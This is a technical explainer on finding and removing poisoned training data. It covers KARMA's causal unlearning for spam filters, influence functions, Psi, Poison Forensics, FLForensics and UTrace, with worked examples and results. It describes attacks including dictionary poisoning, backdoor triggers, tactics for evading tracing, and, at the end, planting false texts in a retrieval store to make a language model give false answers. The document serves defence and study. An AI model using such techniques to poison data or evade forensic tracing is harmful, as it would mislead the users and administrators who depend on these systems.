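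An oracle dataset is probably less sensitive to wrong labels than these clean sets, because KARMA uses it to count errors rather than to train. One wrong label among 10,000 changes the measured accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. But KARMA will unlearn any group of training samples if doing so raises that accuracy at all, so a batch of similar mistakes could determine whether it unlearns a group that otherwise has little effect. If the reviewer accepts 50 false reports that the same scam is legitimate, unlearning the samples that taught the filter to block it will seem to correct 50 errors.

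### Choosing a repair and measuring it

Accuracy on the oracle dataset can't show how well the repair worked, even if every label is right, because some of the removals that KARMA keeps will have scored well on that dataset by luck.

Suppose KARMA tries removing 200 groups of training samples, one group at a time, all unrelated to the errors. Removing any one group changes how ten items in the oracle dataset are classified, and each change is equally likely to correct an error or create one. About 75 of the 200 removals will correct more errors than they create, and the best will probably correct nine and create one. An administrator who keeps the successful removals will see accuracy rise on the oracle dataset but not on new mail.

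The large share of errors makes the score even less reliable. In the least damaging dictionary attack, the poisoned filter correctly classified 81% of ordinary mail, but it would have correctly classified only 30% of an oracle dataset built by the recipe above. A repair that reversed every verdict would raise accuracy on the oracle dataset to 70% while cutting accuracy on ordinary mail to 19%.

Cao and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring accuracy on the 25,870 test emails, which KARMA had not used. An administrator needs a similar set, made from a random sample of mail whose labels the reviewer has checked. It can be much smaller, since 1,000 emails would be enough to measure an accuracy of 95% to within about 1.4 percentage points.

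Copies of the same message should not appear in both the oracle dataset and the test set, or the test will partly measure how well the repair handles emails that guided it. If the administrator tries several repairs on the test set and keeps the one with the best result, the choice again depends partly on luck, and the administrator needs new mail to find out how good that repair is.

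## Finding the poisoned training data by causal unlearning

Once the administrator has a verified oracle dataset, KARMA can search for the training samples that caused the errors. Cao and colleagues call this search causal unlearning.

### The counterfactual test

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened under different conditions. Here it concerns what the filter would do if certain emails had never been in its training set. For a group G of training samples,

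effect of G = accuracy without G − accuracy with G

where both accuracies are measured on the oracle dataset. If the effect is greater than zero, G is a cause of the verified errors.

Removing clean but unhelpful samples can also raise accuracy, so a positive effect does not show that anybody tampered with G. When Cao and colleagues ran KARMA on the email collection before adding any poison, accuracy rose by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. They attributed this to mistakes in the original data.

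Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, found the same thing with medical records. They trained models to predict cancer from the records of 1,000 patients and scored each patient by how much, on average, adding their record to different subsets of the others improved the model. Removing the lowest-scoring patients made predictions for new patients more accurate, although nobody had poisoned the data.

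In another test, the data from one of 22 health centres had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Age was the best predictor across the whole population, but at this centre the patients who developed the disease were not significantly older than the others. Ghorbani and Zou suspect this explains the negative value. A counterfactual test might well have identified the centre's records as a cause of errors, and a reviewer would have found nothing wrong with them.

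Training data that is harmful but not poisoned may be common. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) reports that about 16% of the texts in a curated collection for training language models had negative value.

### How KARMA searches

Even 20 training emails can form more than a million different groups, so KARMA cannot test every group in a real training set. It tests groups of similar emails, on the theory that similar samples with the same label have similar effects on the model. To compare two emails, it uses a divergence score:

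divergence = 1 / number of features the two emails share

For a spam filter, the features are mostly words. Two emails with 50 words in common have a divergence of 0.02, and two with one word in common have a divergence of 1.

The search has six steps.

1. KARMA separates the verified errors into blocked legitimate mail and missed spam, then sorts each kind into clusters of similar emails. The centre of a cluster is the list of words that its members share.
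2. For each centre, it finds the training email with the lowest divergence. This email is the seed of a possible cause.
3. It grows a cluster from the seed by repeatedly adding the training email that shares the most words with all the emails already in the cluster.
4. It unlearns larger and larger parts of the cluster, measures accuracy on the oracle dataset each time, and stops at the first peak. If accuracy falls at the first test, it treats the cluster as clean.
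5. When it has used up its seeds, it picks new ones at random from the remaining training emails until it has examined all of them. It then goes through the suspicious clusters and unlearns those that raise accuracy.
6. It repeats the search on the updated model until accuracy reaches the administrator's target or no cluster helps.

An attacker might try to hide poison from the search by making it look unlike the reported errors. Step 5 makes this harder because KARMA eventually examines every training email, and the errors determine only which ones it examines first.

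KARMA saves time in step 2 by arranging the training emails in a tree, where each branch lists all the words used in the emails below it. If that list shares fewer words with the centre than the best email found so far does, KARMA skips the branch, because no email on it can share more.

In step 4, measuring accuracy is slow because the filter has to classify the oracle dataset again. KARMA therefore begins with large steps. Suppose it unlearns 100, 200, 300 and 400 emails, and accuracy first falls at 400. The peak must lie between 200 and 400, so KARMA goes back to 200 and moves up in steps of 10, the square root of 100. It then narrows the range again with smaller steps. Finding a peak at 317 emails this way takes roughly 25 measurements instead of more than 300. (A large first step has a drawback, since a small batch of poison could go unnoticed if KARMA removes it together with many useful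 emails.)

KARMA stops at the first peak because a later, higher one might include many clean emails. If it stops too early, it can still find the remaining poison from another seed.

The pseudocode for the final check in step 5 may contain a mistake. It compares accuracy after each removal with the original accuracy, and does not update that baseline as the model improves. Read literally, it would accept a harmful removal if earlier removals had already raised accuracy enough. The text describes a stricter rule, in which removing each cluster must itself raise accuracy.

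### A worked example with 20 emails

Take a very simple filter. It calls a word suspicious if more spam than legitimate training emails contain it, and it blocks any email with at least one suspicious word. Its training set has 20 emails:

- Nine are legitimate and contain one relevant word each. Three say "meeting", three "report", two "budget" and one "agenda".
- Seven are ordinary spam. One says "casino" and "pills", one says only "pills", and five say "prize".
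- Four are dictionary emails labelled spam. Each contains all seven of these words and also "parking".

The oracle dataset has six emails. Four are legitimate messages that the filter wrongly blocked: "meeting report", "budget meeting", "report agenda" and "parking meeting". The other two are spam that it correctly blocked, one about a casino and one about pills. The filter's accuracy on the dataset is therefore two out of six.

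The blocked message "parking meeting" shares two words with each dictionary email and at most one with any other training email, so KARMA picks a dictionary email as the seed. The other three dictionary emails join the cluster next because they share all eight words with the seed. The spam about a casino and pills joins fifth, and the spam about pills joins sixth.

| Emails removed | Last email removed | What changes | Correct out of 6 |
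|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | | 2 |
| 1 | Dictionary email | "meeting report" gets through | 3 |
| 2 | Dictionary email | "budget meeting" gets through | 4 |
| 3 | Dictionary email | "report agenda" gets through | 5 |
| 4 | Dictionary email | "parking meeting" gets through | 6 |
| 5 | Casino and pills spam | Casino spam gets through | 5 |
| 6 | Pills spam | Pills spam gets through | 4 |

The first removal helps because "meeting" and "report" each occur in three legitimate emails. With four dictionary emails in the training set, both words are more common in spam. Removing one makes them equally common in spam and legitimate mail, so they no longer count as evidence of spam. "Parking" occurs in no legitimate training email, so it counts as evidence of spam until the last dictionary email is removed.

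KARMA stops after removing four emails, which are exactly the poisoned ones. It could have removed the fifth email as well if the oracle dataset had not included the correctly blocked casino spam.

The counterfactual test can also miss a cause. If the attacker in the example had sent eight dictionary emails, removing any four would leave four, which is still enough to block all four legitimate messages, so the effect of the removed group would be zero. KARMA can avoid this if its first step removes five or more of them at once. But if the poison came in two batches with few words in common, KARMA would put them in separate clusters and test each with the other still in place, so either batch could hide the effect of the other.

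### Results on 95 poisoned training sets

Cao and colleagues made 95 poisoned versions of their training set of 465,661 emails. For 45 of them, they simulated 1,000 crowd workers who labelled about 466 emails each. Between 5% and 30% of the workers were malicious, and they mislabelled either everything, only spam, only legitimate mail, or only emails with certain words, such as "laptop". The other 50 versions contained dictionary attacks, in which poison made up about 0.5% to 4% of the training set and came in as many as 26 batches of similar emails.

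| | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned emails found (true positive rate) | 98.0% | 99.2% | 99.97% |
| Clean emails left alone (true negative rate) | 85.5% | 90.8% | 94.3% |
| Run time, as a multiple of training time | 3.81 | 6.21 | 34.1 |

KARMA's true positive rates are very high. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* studies how to repair a model after finding only part of the bad data, and treats finding all of it as unrealistic. However, KARMA needs many verified errors to reach such high rates. In one mislabelling attack, its true positive rate fell from 98.2% to 83.2% when the oracle dataset contained only a tenth of the errors.

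After the repair, accuracy on the separate test set was within 0.9 percentage points of its original level for the mislabelling attacks. For the dictionary attacks, it was within 0.3 points of its original 94.8%.

The true negative rates are less impressive. Cao and colleagues attribute them partly to noise in the original emails. Removing some noisy emails raises accuracy, while others make no difference but are removed because they are clustered with poisoned emails. Ordinary errors may also have contributed. Even without poisoning, a filter with an accuracy of 94.8% misclassifies about 1,340 of 25,870 emails, so the oracle datasets probably contained many errors that the attacks had not caused. KARMA would have searched for the causes of those errors too, and could have found them only among clean emails.

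The filters lost about 9% of their clean training data and remained as accurate as before, perhaps because large training sets often contain a lot of repetition. In *Data Pruning*, Freese and Theunissen (2026) discarded roughly 90% of the training images in a collection of handwritten digits, and 40% of those in CIFAR-10, with a negligible loss of accuracy. When they discarded images at random instead, accuracy was only about two points lower on CIFAR-10, and the difference was even smaller on the digits. They also found evidence that samples which are redundant in a large training set can become important once similar ones are removed. So the restored accuracy is good evidence that KARMA removed the poison, but weak evidence that the clean emails it removed were useless.

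The run time grows in proportion to the size of the training set and the number of rounds. For a detector that takes a day to train, the median run time would be about six days and the maximum about a month. The administrator does not have to wait for the search to finish, because KARMA can repair the model as it finds each cluster. Reaching 90% accuracy took at most 15.1 times the training time.

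### Other classifiers and other measures of similarity

Most of the tests used SpamBayes, but Cao and colleagues also tried two other detectors. One was a spam filter they built around a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates two classes. The filter used 1,900 common spam words as features and was 95.88% accurate before the attacks. KARMA restored its accuracy to within one percentage point of that level.

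The other was a version of Zozzle, the JavaScript malware detector, trained with 15,520 poisoned scripts. KARMA found 98.9% of them and restored accuracy to within 0.9 points. Cao and colleagues do not give a true negative rate for either detector, so we can't tell how many clean samples a reviewer would have had to read.

KARMA did much worse when it used Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers, instead of the divergence score. In many cases it never got back to the original accuracy. This happened because Euclidean distance also counts the words that two emails do not share.

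Suppose the filter has blocked a legitimate email of 100 words. A dictionary email of 1,500 words contains 60 of them, and a harmless training email of 30 words contains 5. Counting each word as present or absent, the blocked email differs from the dictionary email in 1,480 words and from the harmless one in 120. The Euclidean distances are the square roots of these numbers, about 38 and 11, so the harmless email appears much closer. The divergence scores are 1/60 and 1/5, which correctly point to the dictionary email. (For the same reason, KARMA may tend to flag long clean emails, since they share words with almost everything.)

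A third measure accounted for how often each word occurred in the cluster. It raised the median true negative rate from 90.8% to 92.3% but lowered the median true positive rate from 99.2% to 92.3%. Accuracy still recovered to within one point.

### How much reading KARMA saves

Cao and colleagues claim that KARMA reduces the administrator's work more than thirtyfold when 1% of the training set is poisoned. The administrator reads an oracle dataset 2% the size of the training set and a cause set 1% its size, instead of the whole training set.

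This leaves out the clean emails that KARMA flags along with the poison. At the median rates, KARMA would flag about 4,600 of the 4,657 poisoned emails and about 42,400 of the 461,000 clean ones, a precision of about 10%. The reviewer would have to read these and the oracle dataset, about 56,000 emails in total. That is 12% of the training set, so the saving is about eightfold.

The same calculation for other amounts of poison gives the following figures.

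| Poisoned share of training set | Poisoned emails flagged | Clean emails flagged | Precision | Reduction in reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2,300 | 42,600 | 5% | 8.6 times |
| 1% | 4,600 | 42,400 | 10% | 8.3 times |
| 4% | 18,500 | 41,100 | 31% | 6.8 times |
| 30% | 138,600 | 30,000 | 82% | 2.6 times |

These figures are estimates that Cao and colleagues do not report. They use the median rates over all 95 attacks for every amount of poison, although the rates probably vary with the attack. The saving at 1% would be about sixfold with the lowest true negative rate and about twelvefold with the highest. The estimates also leave out the false reports that the reviewer must read and reject.

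An eightfold reduction is still useful, but it leaves a lot of work. At 2.3 minutes per email, the speed of the analysts in Bono's trial, one full-time reviewer would need about 1,800 hours, or most of a year, to check 47,000 flagged emails.

The administrator could skip this second check. Cao and colleagues measured the restored accuracy without it, so the filters recovered even though KARMA had unlearned thousands of clean emails. The reviewer would then read only the oracle dataset, which would cut the reading fiftyfold. But the administrator would not learn which emails were poisoned or who had sent them, and would have less protection against selective reporting.

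A compromise would be to read a sample from each cluster. In the attacks that Cao and colleagues plot, KARMA unlearned at most about 35 clusters, so 20 emails from each would be at most about 700. These samples would quickly identify clusters that are almost entirely poison or almost entirely clean mail. Mixed clusters would need more reading, and Cao and colleagues do not report how common they were.

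### Estimating influence without removing anything

KARMA has to update the model for every group it tests. Influence functions, an older idea from statistics, estimate the effect of removing a training sample without changing the model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) made them practical for larger models.

If a model has n training samples, removing sample z changes the loss, or penalty, on a new input x by approximately

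(1/n) × ∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) describes how the loss on z responds to small changes in the model's parameters, and ∇L(x) does the same for x. H describes how strongly the training data as a whole constrain the parameters. If the result is negative, removing z should reduce the loss on x, so z may be poisoned. The part of the calculation that involves H takes a lot of computation, but it needs to be done only once for each x, and the result can then be combined quickly with every training sample.

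Koh and Liang used this to trace errors in a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. They removed 20 of the 24 young children from the training data, leaving three who had returned and one who had not. The model then misclassified many children. They calculated how much each of the roughly 20,000 training patients had influenced one of these errors, and the four remaining children had 30 to 40 times as much influence as anyone else. Three of them had pushed the model towards the error and one had pushed against it. Their records were correct, so the remedy would be to add more children's records, not to remove these.

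Cao and colleagues argue that KARMA is more accurate than influence functions because it directly measures the effect of removing data. For example, they say that Koh and Liang's method requires an administrator to inspect 30% of the training data when 10% is poisoned. At the median rates, KARMA would flag about 18% of the training data in that case, and the oracle dataset adds another 2%, so the advantage is fairly small.

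The comparison is also unfair to Koh and Liang. In their test, they flipped the labels of 10% of about 4,100 emails and ranked each email by its influence on the model's loss on that same email. They used no error reports, whereas KARMA had thousands of verified ones. A fairer test would calculate each training email's influence on the errors in the oracle dataset, but Cao and colleagues did not try this.

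Influence functions are less suited to estimating the effect of many samples together, because the formula assumes a small change to the training data and removing thousands of poisoned emails is a large one. Koh and Liang left open how to deal with such groups. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, using simple linear classifiers, including a spam filter. They removed groups that ranged from 0.25% to 25% of the training data, retrained the model, and compared the actual effect with the sum of the estimates for the individual samples.

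The estimates were often far off in size, but they ranked the groups well, with a rank correlation with the real effects of between 0.89 and 0.99 (1 is a perfect match). In most settings the estimates were too small, and therefore cautious. The exception was groups whose removal reduces the loss on a test input, which include poison. Koh and colleagues also show that good ranking is not guaranteed in theory.

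Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, add a correction for large groups that makes the estimates for linear models more accurate. For neural networks, even the estimates for single samples often match retraining poorly, according to Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*

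For a filter like those in KARMA's tests, influence functions could rank the groups with little computation, and KARMA could then unlearn only the most suspicious ones to measure their real effect. An administrator who knows who labelled each email could also group the emails by worker instead of by similarity, which would take only 1,000 tests for 1,000 workers. This would help find workers who mislabel everything, because the emails they labelled may have little else in common.

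### Labels that cause an error together

Chakarov, Nori and colleagues (2016) deal with joint causes differently in *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks*. They compare training labels to votes. If candidate A wins an election by 56 votes to 45, A would still have won if any one supporter had not voted, but every supporter who voted contributed to the victory.

They solve this by considering other ways the votes could have gone and asking how often one voter would have made the difference. This measure, the probability of sufficiency, comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation. For a training label, it is the probability that, in cases where the label is different and the error does not occur, restoring the actual label would bring the error back.

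Suppose a filter blocks an invoice if at least three of five similar training emails are labelled "spam", and all five are mislabelled that way. Correcting one label leaves four, so the filter still blocks the invoice, and testing the labels one at a time finds no cause. To score one label, we change it to "legitimate" and consider the 16 possible combinations of the other four. In 11 of them, at most two emails are labelled spam, so the filter delivers the invoice. In 6 of those 11, exactly two are labelled spam, so changing the scored label back to "spam" makes three and blocks the invoice again. The score is 6/11, or about 55%. A label on an unrelated email would score zero.

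This example treats all 16 combinations as equally likely. Chakarov and colleagues assume that most training labels are right, so their tool, Psi, gives more weight to combinations close to the actual labels. If each of the other four labels had only a 10% chance of being different, the score would be 93%.

Retraining a model for every combination would take far too long, so Psi uses an approximation based on a single training run. Chakarov and colleagues tested it on 2,000 film reviews and 4,000 income records. To imitate a systematic mistake, they gave the same label to about a tenth of the samples in each set, for example, to every review containing a particular word. They then flipped the labels that Psi flagged, without checking them, and measured the error rate on new data.

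| Data and model | Suggested labels that were wrong | Error rate before the mistake | With the mistake | After Psi's changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, logistic regression | 58% | 14% | 24% | 19% |
| Reviews, decision trees | 100% | 18% | 26% | 21% |
| Income, logistic regression | 70% | 19% | 25% | 23% |
| Income, decision trees | 100% | 18% | 24% | 19% |

Psi's changes undid between a third and five sixths of the damage. (Chakarov and colleagues describe the percentages in the second column as precision in the main text, but as the share of the introduced errors that Psi found in a caption.) With random mistakes in artificial data, the percentages ranged from 11% to 93%, but those mistakes had raised the error rate by only one or two points, so Psi had few errors to trace.

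Psi's precision was much higher than KARMA's estimated 10%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because 10% of the labels in Psi's tests were wrong. At that level of poisoning, KARMA's median rates imply a precision of about 55%. Psi also took 24 minutes on the reviews and 58 minutes on the income records, which are about a hundred times smaller than KARMA's training set.

The greater obstacle to using Psi on spam filters is that, like DUTI, it detects only wrong labels, so it is better suited to mislabelling by crowd workers than to dictionary attacks. When workers are dishonest, Psi's scores might reveal wrong labels that KARMA misses because the labels mask one another's effects.

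## Tracing one reported error, and telling poisoning from ordinary mistakes

A verified error shows that the classifier mislabeled an input, but not why. The administrator needs to know the cause because the remedies differ. Removing training samples helps if somebody tampered with them, but not if the training data just lacked a certain kind of mail. In that case, removing samples may also lead to an accusation against someone who did nothing wrong.

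### Possible causes

A filter can misclassify an email for at least five reasons. Its training data may have been poisoned, may contain honest labeling mistakes (innocent label noise), or may include too few examples of some kind of mail. The mail itself may have changed since training (drift), or a sender may have crafted the message to fool a filter that has nothing wrong with it (evasion). Filters also get some borderline messages wrong simply because no filter is perfect.

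| Cause | Typical verified errors | Easily confused with |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning in bulk | Many blocked legitimate emails, starting when the filter retrains | Honest but systematic mislabelling |
| Poisoning with a target or trigger | Very few errors, all sharing one target or one odd feature | Evasion |
| Innocent label noise | Scattered errors, or errors on one kind of mail if labellers shared a misunderstanding | A malicious labeller |
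| Missing training data | Errors on one kind of mail from the first day | Drift |
| Drift | Errors on new topics, senders or formats, growing over time | Missing training data |
| Evasion | Missed spam with strange wording, and hardly any blocked legitimate mail | A backdoor |

It is sometimes hard to tell poisoning from an ordinary mistake by looking only at the errors. A crowd worker who labels every invoice "spam" out of malice does the same damage as one who misread the instructions. In both cases, a search of the training data would find the same emails, and removing them would fix the filter. Only the worker's intentions differ, so the administrator has to look for other evidence, for example by asking the worker or checking who profits from the errors.

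A backdoor and an evasion attack can also look identical, since in both, spam with an odd phrase reaches the inbox. If a few training emails contain the same phrase, the administrator can make the filter unlearn them and then run the message through it again. If the message is now caught, the filter probably learned from those emails to let it through. If no training email contains anything like the phrase, evasion is more likely.

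Distinguishing missing data from drift is less important, because the remedy for both is to add examples, such as the children's records missing from Koh and Liang's hospital model.

Old versions of the filter can help narrow down the cause of an error. Suppose the administrator runs a reported message through the last five versions, and only the newest gets it wrong. Something that changed in the latest retraining probably caused the error, so the newly added training data is the place to look. If all five versions get it wrong, recent poisoning is unlikely, and a gap in the data, drift or evasion becomes more plausible. The check is not conclusive, because the poison may be older than the oldest saved version, and legitimate new data can also make the filter misclassify a borderline message.

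### A jump in the number of errors

Administrators may first suspect an attack because verified errors have become more frequent. A short calculation shows how much they can infer from this. If errors arrive independently at an average rate of λ per week, the probability of exactly k in a week follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = λᵏe^(−λ) / k!

In the earlier invented example, the administrator received 4 reports of blocked mail a week. With λ = 4, the probability of 12 or more reports in one week is 0.09%. Chance alone would produce such a week about once in 21 years, so something has almost certainly changed.

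The administrator cannot use this calculation to identify what changed. Users saw 10% of the 200 wrongly blocked emails and reported 20% of those they saw, which produced the 4 reports. A dictionary attack that tripled the errors to 600 would raise the expected number of reports to 12. So would a merger that brought in 400 more wrongly blocked emails a week from unfamiliar business partners. If the IT department reminded everybody to check the junk folder, and users then saw 30% of blocked mail, the administrator would also expect 12 reports, although the filter was working as before.

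The assumption of independence can also fail. If the filter blocks a newsletter and four people report it, those four reports have one cause. Suppose all reports come in groups of four, with one group a week on average. At least three groups, and so at least 12 reports, would then arrive in 8% of weeks, or about four times a year. The administrator should therefore count distinct messages or campaigns, not reports.

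### Tracing one error by clearing the innocent data

KARMA needs many verified errors, but a focused attack or a backdoor may produce only one. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) describes a traceback system for neural networks that starts from a single error. It rules out harmless training samples until only the suspected poison remains, whereas KARMA searches for the harmful clusters directly.

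The system needs the misclassified input, the wrong label, the model and the complete training data. It measures the model's confidence in the wrong label by the loss on that label, which is −ln(p) if the model gives the label probability p. A loss near zero means high confidence. The search then has five steps.

1. For each training sample, the system calculates how the last layer of the network would have to change for the model to forget that sample, meaning that it would give every class the same probability. Samples that affected the model in similar ways get similar results.
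2. It uses these results to split the samples into two clusters.
3. It unlearns each cluster separately. To do this, it continues training the model until it gives equal probabilities on the samples in the cluster but still classifies the other samples correctly.
4. It measures the loss on the reported error again. If unlearning a cluster has not raised the loss, the cluster is innocent and the system sets it aside.
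5. It splits the remaining samples in two and repeats the test. When it cannot clear any more, it reports what is left as the poison.

In one test, Shan and colleagues put a backdoor into a model trained on CIFAR-10, using a yellow square as the trigger. The average loss on the attacker's label was 0.09, which corresponds to a probability of about 91%. Unlearning an innocent cluster lowered the loss to 0.02, a probability of 98%, while unlearning a poisoned cluster raised it to 6.91, a probability of 0.1%. Unlearning innocent data makes the error more likely because that data had trained the model toward the correct answer, and the poison makes up a larger share of the data that remains.

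The test gives only a yes or no for each cluster, which helps because poison usually works as a group, so the contribution of any one sample is small and hard to measure. When Shan and colleagues tried influence functions on the same backdoor, precision and recall were both below 69%. On ImageNet, with its 1.28 million pictures, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

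The evaluation of Poison Forensics covered six attacks, some on more than one dataset, for a total of nine settings. It traced 1,000 successful misclassifications in each setting. The results below are from five of the nine.

| Attack | Training data | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor (yellow square) | 50,000 small pictures | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| Backdoor (optimised trigger) | 2.6 million photos of faces | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
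| Backdoor (real eyeglasses) | 762 photos of faces | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| Clean-label, no trigger | 50,000 small pictures | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 600,000 software samples | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

The lowest precision in any setting was 98.4% and the lowest recall 96.8%. With the yellow square, 5,000 of the 50,000 training pictures were poisoned. The system would have flagged about 4,945 of them and only 25 clean ones, which leaves the reviewer very little innocent data to sort out. (At the same level of poisoning, KARMA's median rates imply a precision of about 55%, although it worked on email and a different kind of attack.)

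The poisoned photos that the system missed seem to have contributed little to the attack. In the test with eyeglasses, Shan and colleagues removed those photos from the training set and repeated the attack, and its success rate fell by only 0.08%. Removing the same number of poisoned photos at random lowered it by 1.02%.

### Attackers who try to avoid tracing

Shan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how the system worked. In one approach, the attackers altered the poison to resemble clean data in the clustering step. This made tracing slightly harder but weakened the attack much more. For the face-recognition backdoor, the attack's success rate dropped to 28%, while tracing precision and recall stayed at about 96%. When the poison was altered further, the attack stopped working.

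Another attacker added harmless "helper" samples to fill the space between the clean data and the poison. With 10,000 of them, precision on the face-recognition backdoor fell from 99.8% to 94.1%, but the attack then worked only 21% of the time. (The paper's overview puts the largest loss from any countermeasure at under four percentage points, which doesn't match this figure.)

Splitting the poison into two separate groups weakened the backdoor less, and it still worked at least 97% of the time. The tracing method's precision and recall fell by only about three points. Shan and colleagues think the two groups stayed close together because both taught the model the same trigger. Even when the attacker controlled half of the training data, precision remained above 95% and recall above 92%.

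These results are encouraging, but the people who designed the system also designed the attacks on it. In *UTrace*, Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) point out a weakness in step 3. Training a model to give equal probabilities on some samples is not the same as retraining it without them, and they argue that an attacker can exploit the difference.

### Poisoning or an ordinary mistake?

Poison Forensics can also help determine whether poisoning caused an error. An ordinary mistake, or one caused by evasion, depends on what the model has learned overall, so unlearning any large part of the training data should affect the error. If the system cannot rule out either of the first two clusters as a source of the error, it classifies the error as not caused by poisoning and stops.

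Shan and colleagues tried this on 2,000 inputs from four evasion attacks and 500 ordinary misclassifications, and the system judged all 2,500 correctly. If these cases were independent, the true rate of false alarms would probably be below about 0.12%. But they came from only five classification tasks, so they are weaker evidence than 2,500 independent cases would be.

The test also cannot separate all the causes an administrator would want to tell apart, because it checks only whether the error depends on a particular group of training samples. A worker who mislabelled every invoice by mistake would also produce such a group, and the system might well report it as poison. Shan and colleagues did not test systematic labelling mistakes, gaps in the data or drift, and they say a full study of errors without poisoning is beyond the scope of their work.

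### Training data dominated by one class

Later work found that Poison Forensics can wrongly flag many clean examples when some classes in the training set are much larger than others. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) took 20,431 CIFAR-10 pictures with very unequal class sizes and put a trigger on 10% of them. The attacker's target label was one of the larger classes. Poison Forensics found all of the roughly 2,000 poisoned pictures, but it also flagged 18.9% of the clean ones, or about 3,500 pictures. Its precision was therefore roughly 37%.

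A likely reason is that a large class makes the model more likely to give any input that class's label. Unlearning thousands of clean pictures from that class lowers the model's confidence in the wrong label, so the test cannot rule them out as the cause of the error. Spam filters may have the same problem. If 80% of the training mail is spam and the reported error is a blocked invoice, almost any large group of ordinary spam would have helped block it.

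Jia and colleagues deal with this by measuring how much each suspect pushed the model towards the attacker's label on two inputs, the reported one and an unrelated one. Clean data from a large class pushes the model towards that label on both, but poison mainly affects the reported input. On the unbalanced pictures, this method flagged 0.8% of the clean ones and missed 0.5% of the poisoned ones, which works out at a precision of about 93%.

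### Tracing an error to a contributor

Jia and colleagues developed the method, FLForensics, for federated learning, in which many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, the server sends out the current model, each client adjusts it to fit its own data, and the server combines the adjustments. The server never receives the training samples, so it can trace an error only to a client.

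To make tracing possible, the server has to save some of the models and adjustments while training is still going on. When somebody later finds a misclassified input x with the wrong label y, the server gives client i the score

sᵢ = −Σ αₜ ∇L(x, y; wₜ)ᵀ gᵢₜ

where the sum covers the saved rounds in which the client took part. Here wₜ is the model in round t, gᵢₜ is the adjustment that the client sent, αₜ is the size of the step that the server took, and ∇L describes how the loss on the wrong label responds to changes in the model. A high score means that the client's adjustments moved the model towards the mistake. The server then calculates a second score, s′ᵢ, in the same way for a random input.

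The server groups clients with similar pairs of scores and keeps the groups whose average sᵢ is positive. Suppose 20 malicious clients each have scores of 10 and 1, and 10 honest clients with many examples of the target label each have scores of 6 and 8. The other 70 clients have negative first scores, so the server drops them. For the 30 remaining suspects, the server divides the total of the second scores by the total of the first, which gives a threshold of 100 / 260, or 0.38. The same ratio is 0.1 for the malicious group and 1.33 for the honest group, so the server accuses only the malicious group, whose ratio is below the threshold.

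Jia and colleagues tested three attacks on five datasets, with 20% of the clients malicious. FLForensics classified 95% to 100% of clients correctly. It wrongly flagged at most 3.8% of the honest clients and missed at most 12.5% of the malicious ones. Without the second score, it wrongly flagged more honest clients on CIFAR-10, 9 or 10 of the 80 depending on the attack. Poison Forensics, which the researchers gave access to the clients' data, classified 60% to 100% of clients correctly, though it was marginally better than FLForensics in one test on tweets.

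Attackers could avoid FLForensics mainly by weakening their attack. When malicious clients had only a 20% chance of attacking in each round, the system missed 35% of them, but the backdoor worked just 20% of the time. That success rate might be enough for an attacker who needs to fool the model only once.

FLForensics can also check whether a reported error came from poisoning. If every group of suspects has similar scores for the reported input and the random one, the error was probably an ordinary mistake. This check was right for 48 of 50 errors caused by poisoning and 49 of 50 other errors.

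Poisoning may be a rare cause of errors, in which case most alarms could be false even at those rates. Suppose it caused 10 of 1,000 verified errors. The check would correctly attribute about 10 errors to poisoning but would also attribute about 20 ordinary mistakes to it, so two out of three alarms would be false. The test included only 50 ordinary mistakes, so the true share of ordinary mistakes attributed to poisoning could be anywhere from almost zero to about 11%.

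The method fails against untargeted poisoning, which makes the model worse at everything rather than on particular inputs. A dictionary attack is largely untargeted. In such attacks, the reported error is much like any other input, so the two scores cannot separate the attackers from the rest. Tracing one error therefore complements KARMA's search, which uses thousands of errors and works best when poison does broad damage.

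### Several contributors who share the poison

UTrace, by Rose and colleagues, also traces errors to contributors, but it is built for data owners who may not share their data, such as hospitals with patient records. The owners train a model together through secure multi-party computation, which uses cryptography to let several servers calculate a result without any of them seeing the data. After a reported error, UTrace ranks the owners by responsibility and lists those it flags as responsible. It keeps the scores of individual records secret because they could reveal whose records were in the training data.

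An earlier system, Camel, unlearned each owner's data in turn and checked whether the error went away. This works if one owner supplied all the poison. If two owners supplied copies of the same poison, unlearning either one's data leaves the other copy in place, so neither owner looks responsible. Rose and colleagues show that in an idealised case the approach fails completely with only two such owners, even if the system unlearns perfectly.

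UTrace avoids unlearning. For each training sample, it compares two changes to the model: the one that would best fit the sample and the one that would best fit the reported mistake. If they point in the same direction, the sample probably contributed to the mistake. Two data owners with the same poison both get high scores, because neither score depends on removing the other's data.

Averaging the scores of all of an owner's records can hide the poisoned ones. Suppose one owner has 10,000 records, of which 50 are poisoned and have a similarity of 0.9 to the mistake, while the rest have a similarity of zero. The average is 0.0045, so an honest owner whose records all have a similarity of 0.01 would look more suspicious. If UTrace counts only each owner's 50 most relevant records, the averages become 0.9 and 0.01. Rose and colleagues tested UTrace against ten attacks on images, text and malware,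 and report that it works when little of the data is poisoned and when the poison is spread across several owners.

### Answers drawn from a document store

The same loop can repair systems that are not trained on the poisoned material. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using a collection of documents. The system finds the few texts most similar to the question, often five, and gives them to the model with the question. An attacker who can edit a source such as a wiki can plant false texts there. A few planted texts might make the system answer "Tim Cook" when asked who runs OpenAI.

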